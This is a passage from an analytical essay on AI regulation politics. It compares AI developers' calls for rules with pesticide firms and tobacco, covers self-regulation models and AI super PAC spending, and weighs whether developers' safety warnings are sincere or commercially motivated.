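Pollution and tobacco are much closer comparisons for AI's ordinary consumer harms, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm or software that makes biased credit decisions. As with tobacco, the company has the best data, the harm falls on particular people, and researchers can count cases once they have access to the data. Users can switch products and parents can set controls. Data centres are even more like a polluting factory, and 43 cities voted to restrict their development, according to NDTV Profit. People can recognise these harms without a theory of catastrophe, and the older models apply to them with few changes.

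### Companies that ask for stricter rules

The models of reassurance assume that the informed actor wants a lenient rule, but companies sometimes want a strict one. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for not banning a pesticide. Syngenta had once held the patent on the pesticide and been its only seller. Perlman (2019) explains in *For Safety or Profit?* that banning an old, out-of-patent product makes room in the market for its inventor's newer and more expensive one.

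Suppose a company invented a pesticide that now earns it only $2 million a year because competitors sell cheap copies. If a ban would earn the company an extra $10 million by moving farmers to its new product, it gains $8 million by revealing evidence that the pesticide is harmful. While the patent lasted, the company would have profited more by hiding the same evidence.

Withholding data can also make regulation stricter. Under a *precautionary* rule, regulators keep a product off the market unless they have enough data to show that it is safe, so a company that wants its old product off the market can choose not to supply the data. *Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk* (Winslett 2024), a review of Perlman's later book, reports her finding that American limits on older pesticides became stricter after the country adopted more precautionary rules, and that some innovative companies had lobbied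 for those rules.

Lab Manager's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* describes a study whose main data cover changes from 1996 to 2015 in how much pesticide residue US food may contain. Companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after the researcher accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. Companies also lobbied for stricter limits on their own less profitable products.

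The tactic seems much rarer for medicines. In about 200 cases since 2000, US regulators had to determine whether a company had discontinued a drug because it was unsafe or ineffective. Perlman found only nine in which the company behaved as her theory predicts, and the company got the result it wanted in three of those. She suggests that companies hold back because they fear for their reputations. Harm from a pesticide is also harder to trace than harm from a drug, so the company's own information is more valuable. Winslett mainly criticizes the book for not testing rival explanations directly enough to show how much of the pattern its theory explains.

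AI developers' requests fit this theory only partly. Perlman's companies want strict rules for products that no longer earn them much, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for rules on their most capable models. Such requests make commercial sense if the rules would burden competitors more. A $50 million audit equals 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half for one that takes in $100 million. Critics close to the White House say the large developers want to protect their dominance in this way, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

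The details of OpenAI's proposal count against the simplest version of that charge. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks Congress to apply the rules only to a handful of well-funded laboratories and not to use them to restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Start-ups would be exempt, but a company about to catch up with the leaders would not. Anthropic's proposals would hinder some competitors more directly. Besides the export controls, it wants action against *distillation attacks*, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Both measures would slow Chinese developers, and Anthropic defends them as matters of national security.

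### Voluntary steps that forestall a law

A company may also accept some limits voluntarily to avoid stricter ones. In the model John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett present in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), citizens have to pay to organise before they can influence the law. A company can make organising not worth the cost by cleaning up a little in advance.

Suppose a strict law would be worth $6 million to the factory town, and campaigning for it would cost $2 million. If the company installs a cheap filter that provides $4 million of the benefit, the law would add only $2 million, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so the town has nothing to gain from campaigning. The residents are as well off as if they had campaigned and won, and the company avoids the stricter law.

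The town gains less from this if the company has withheld its measurements, because the company can then forestall the law more cheaply. Suppose the residents think the gas is half as harmful as it is, so they value the law at only $3 million. The company can now prevent a campaign with a filter that does a third of what the law would do, because the residents think the remaining two thirds of the benefit is worth only $2 million. They actually gain $2 million from this filter, half what they would have gained if they had known the truth.

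Maxwell and his colleagues found that companies cut toxic emissions faster in US states with more members of environmental groups. This suggests that companies respond to the threat of regulation, though they may also care more about their reputation in those states.

OpenAI's voluntary incident reports could serve the same purpose, but the company says that industry standards should complement binding rules, not replace them. A company that wanted only to forestall a law probably wouldn't ask Congress to pass one within months, though it might support a mild law to prevent a stricter one. The main dispute of this kind is over *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides the states' own rules. Like the Trump administration, OpenAI used to oppose separate state rules. It now supports several of them, and Lehane calls the plan "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws become a model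 for Congress. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* presents this plan as a backup after the industry's push for a friendly federal law faltered. Even so, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised that the company endorsed mandatory outside audits in Illinois.

### Campaign money on both sides

The tobacco companies set up one joint committee to cast doubt on the harm. Money from the AI industry has instead gone to two opposing political networks. They do much of their spending through *super PACs*, American groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future began in August 2025 with $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI. Public First followed a few months later to oppose it.

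| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One national framework, without rules that "unduly constrain or delay" AI | Stricter safeguards, and no federal override of state laws |
| Known donors | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna ($25 million); the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm ($50 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections); its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
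| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports the donations to Leading the Future, and NDTV Profit reports the spending and results. Anthropic's money went to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm. Anthropic barred its use in elections, which is a real limit, but money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second donation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). At most a quarter of that came from Anthropic.

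The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future about $8 million opposing him, and he lost. Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's high success rate is therefore weak evidence that it changed any results. It seems to have been buying access to likely winners more than persuading voters. But after it spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, he endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

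The messages also differ from the tobacco industry's. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, used advertisements to ask Congress for a national standard in place of state rules. This argument is about who should regulate, and someone can accept it and still believe that AI is very dangerous. The models of manufactured reassurance therefore describe this campaign poorly. The work on lobbying by rival groups describes it better, except that both of these rivals have backers who profit from AI.

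### Sincere or commercial warnings

AI companies' warnings could be sincere, and Anthropic has taken steps unlike anything tobacco companies did in the 1950s. In February, when announcing its first donation, Anthropic (2026) warned that powerful systems could act outside their users' control, months before the public heard of the attack on Hugging Face. It later said that governments should be able to block dangerous models, which could include its own. It also limited the release of Mythos Preview, which presumably cost it sales.

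The warnings could also be good for business. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is telling investors that the product is powerful, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Warnings about future catastrophes may also draw attention away from present harms to consumers, much as Coca-Cola's research on exercise drew attention away from the harms of sugary drinks. Moral and financial motives can coexist. Economists use the term "Baptists and bootleggers" for a coalition in which some people support a rule for moral reasons and others for financial ones, because preachers and illegal sellers both wanted to ban legal sales of alcohol.

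A public call for regulation is weak evidence of sincerity because a developer gives up little by making it. Suppose a developer is equally likely to sincerely want binding rules or to be pretending. If 90 percent of sincere developers and 60 percent of insincere ones would make such a call, hearing one raises the chance that the developer is sincere from 50 to 60 percent. If 50 percent of sincere developers but only 5 percent of insincere ones would let an outside auditor publish whatever it finds, agreeing to this would raise the chance from 50 to 91 percent.

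OpenAI's record is mixed when judged by actions that require some sacrifice. In September it endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against, but only after the legislature had passed all four. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supported the mandatory audits in the FRONTIER Act but did not endorse the whole bill, which would also require developers to disclose safety incidents. OpenAI does favour reporting serious incidents and notifying organisations whose security its models have breached. Its proposed duty to notify would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the edits to the German wiki, because anyone could edit that site.

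The Brockmans' donations are evidence to the contrary. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is". OpenAI says the couple donated in a personal capacity and that it doesn't direct Leading the Future. But Lehane advised on setting up Leading the Future, and the head of Build American AI described OpenAI as one of his funders, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future and OpenAI deny that the company gave any money.

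OpenAI's employees have put pressure on its leaders. The Brockmans dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes an internal message in which Greg Brockman called the group "so much of a distraction for people here". Inc. (2026) reports that people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 to Bores and two other candidates who support AI regulation. That is much less than Brockman gave, but these donors know the company from the inside and may lose money if strict rules reduce its value. Their gifts are therefore better evidence of real concern than a company's statement, although they represent only the employees who chose to give.

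In Perlman's work, companies reveal or withhold information according to the rule they want, which suggests a further test. A developer that wants rules on powerful models in general, but not on its own conduct, would publish incidents that show how capable AI agents are and withhold those that show its staff ignoring alarms. Researchers could sort a developer's published incidents into these two kinds, then do the same for incidents that victims, journalists or courts brought to light. If negligence were much more common in the incidents others revealed, the developer would probably be choosing what to publish to suit the rules it prefers.
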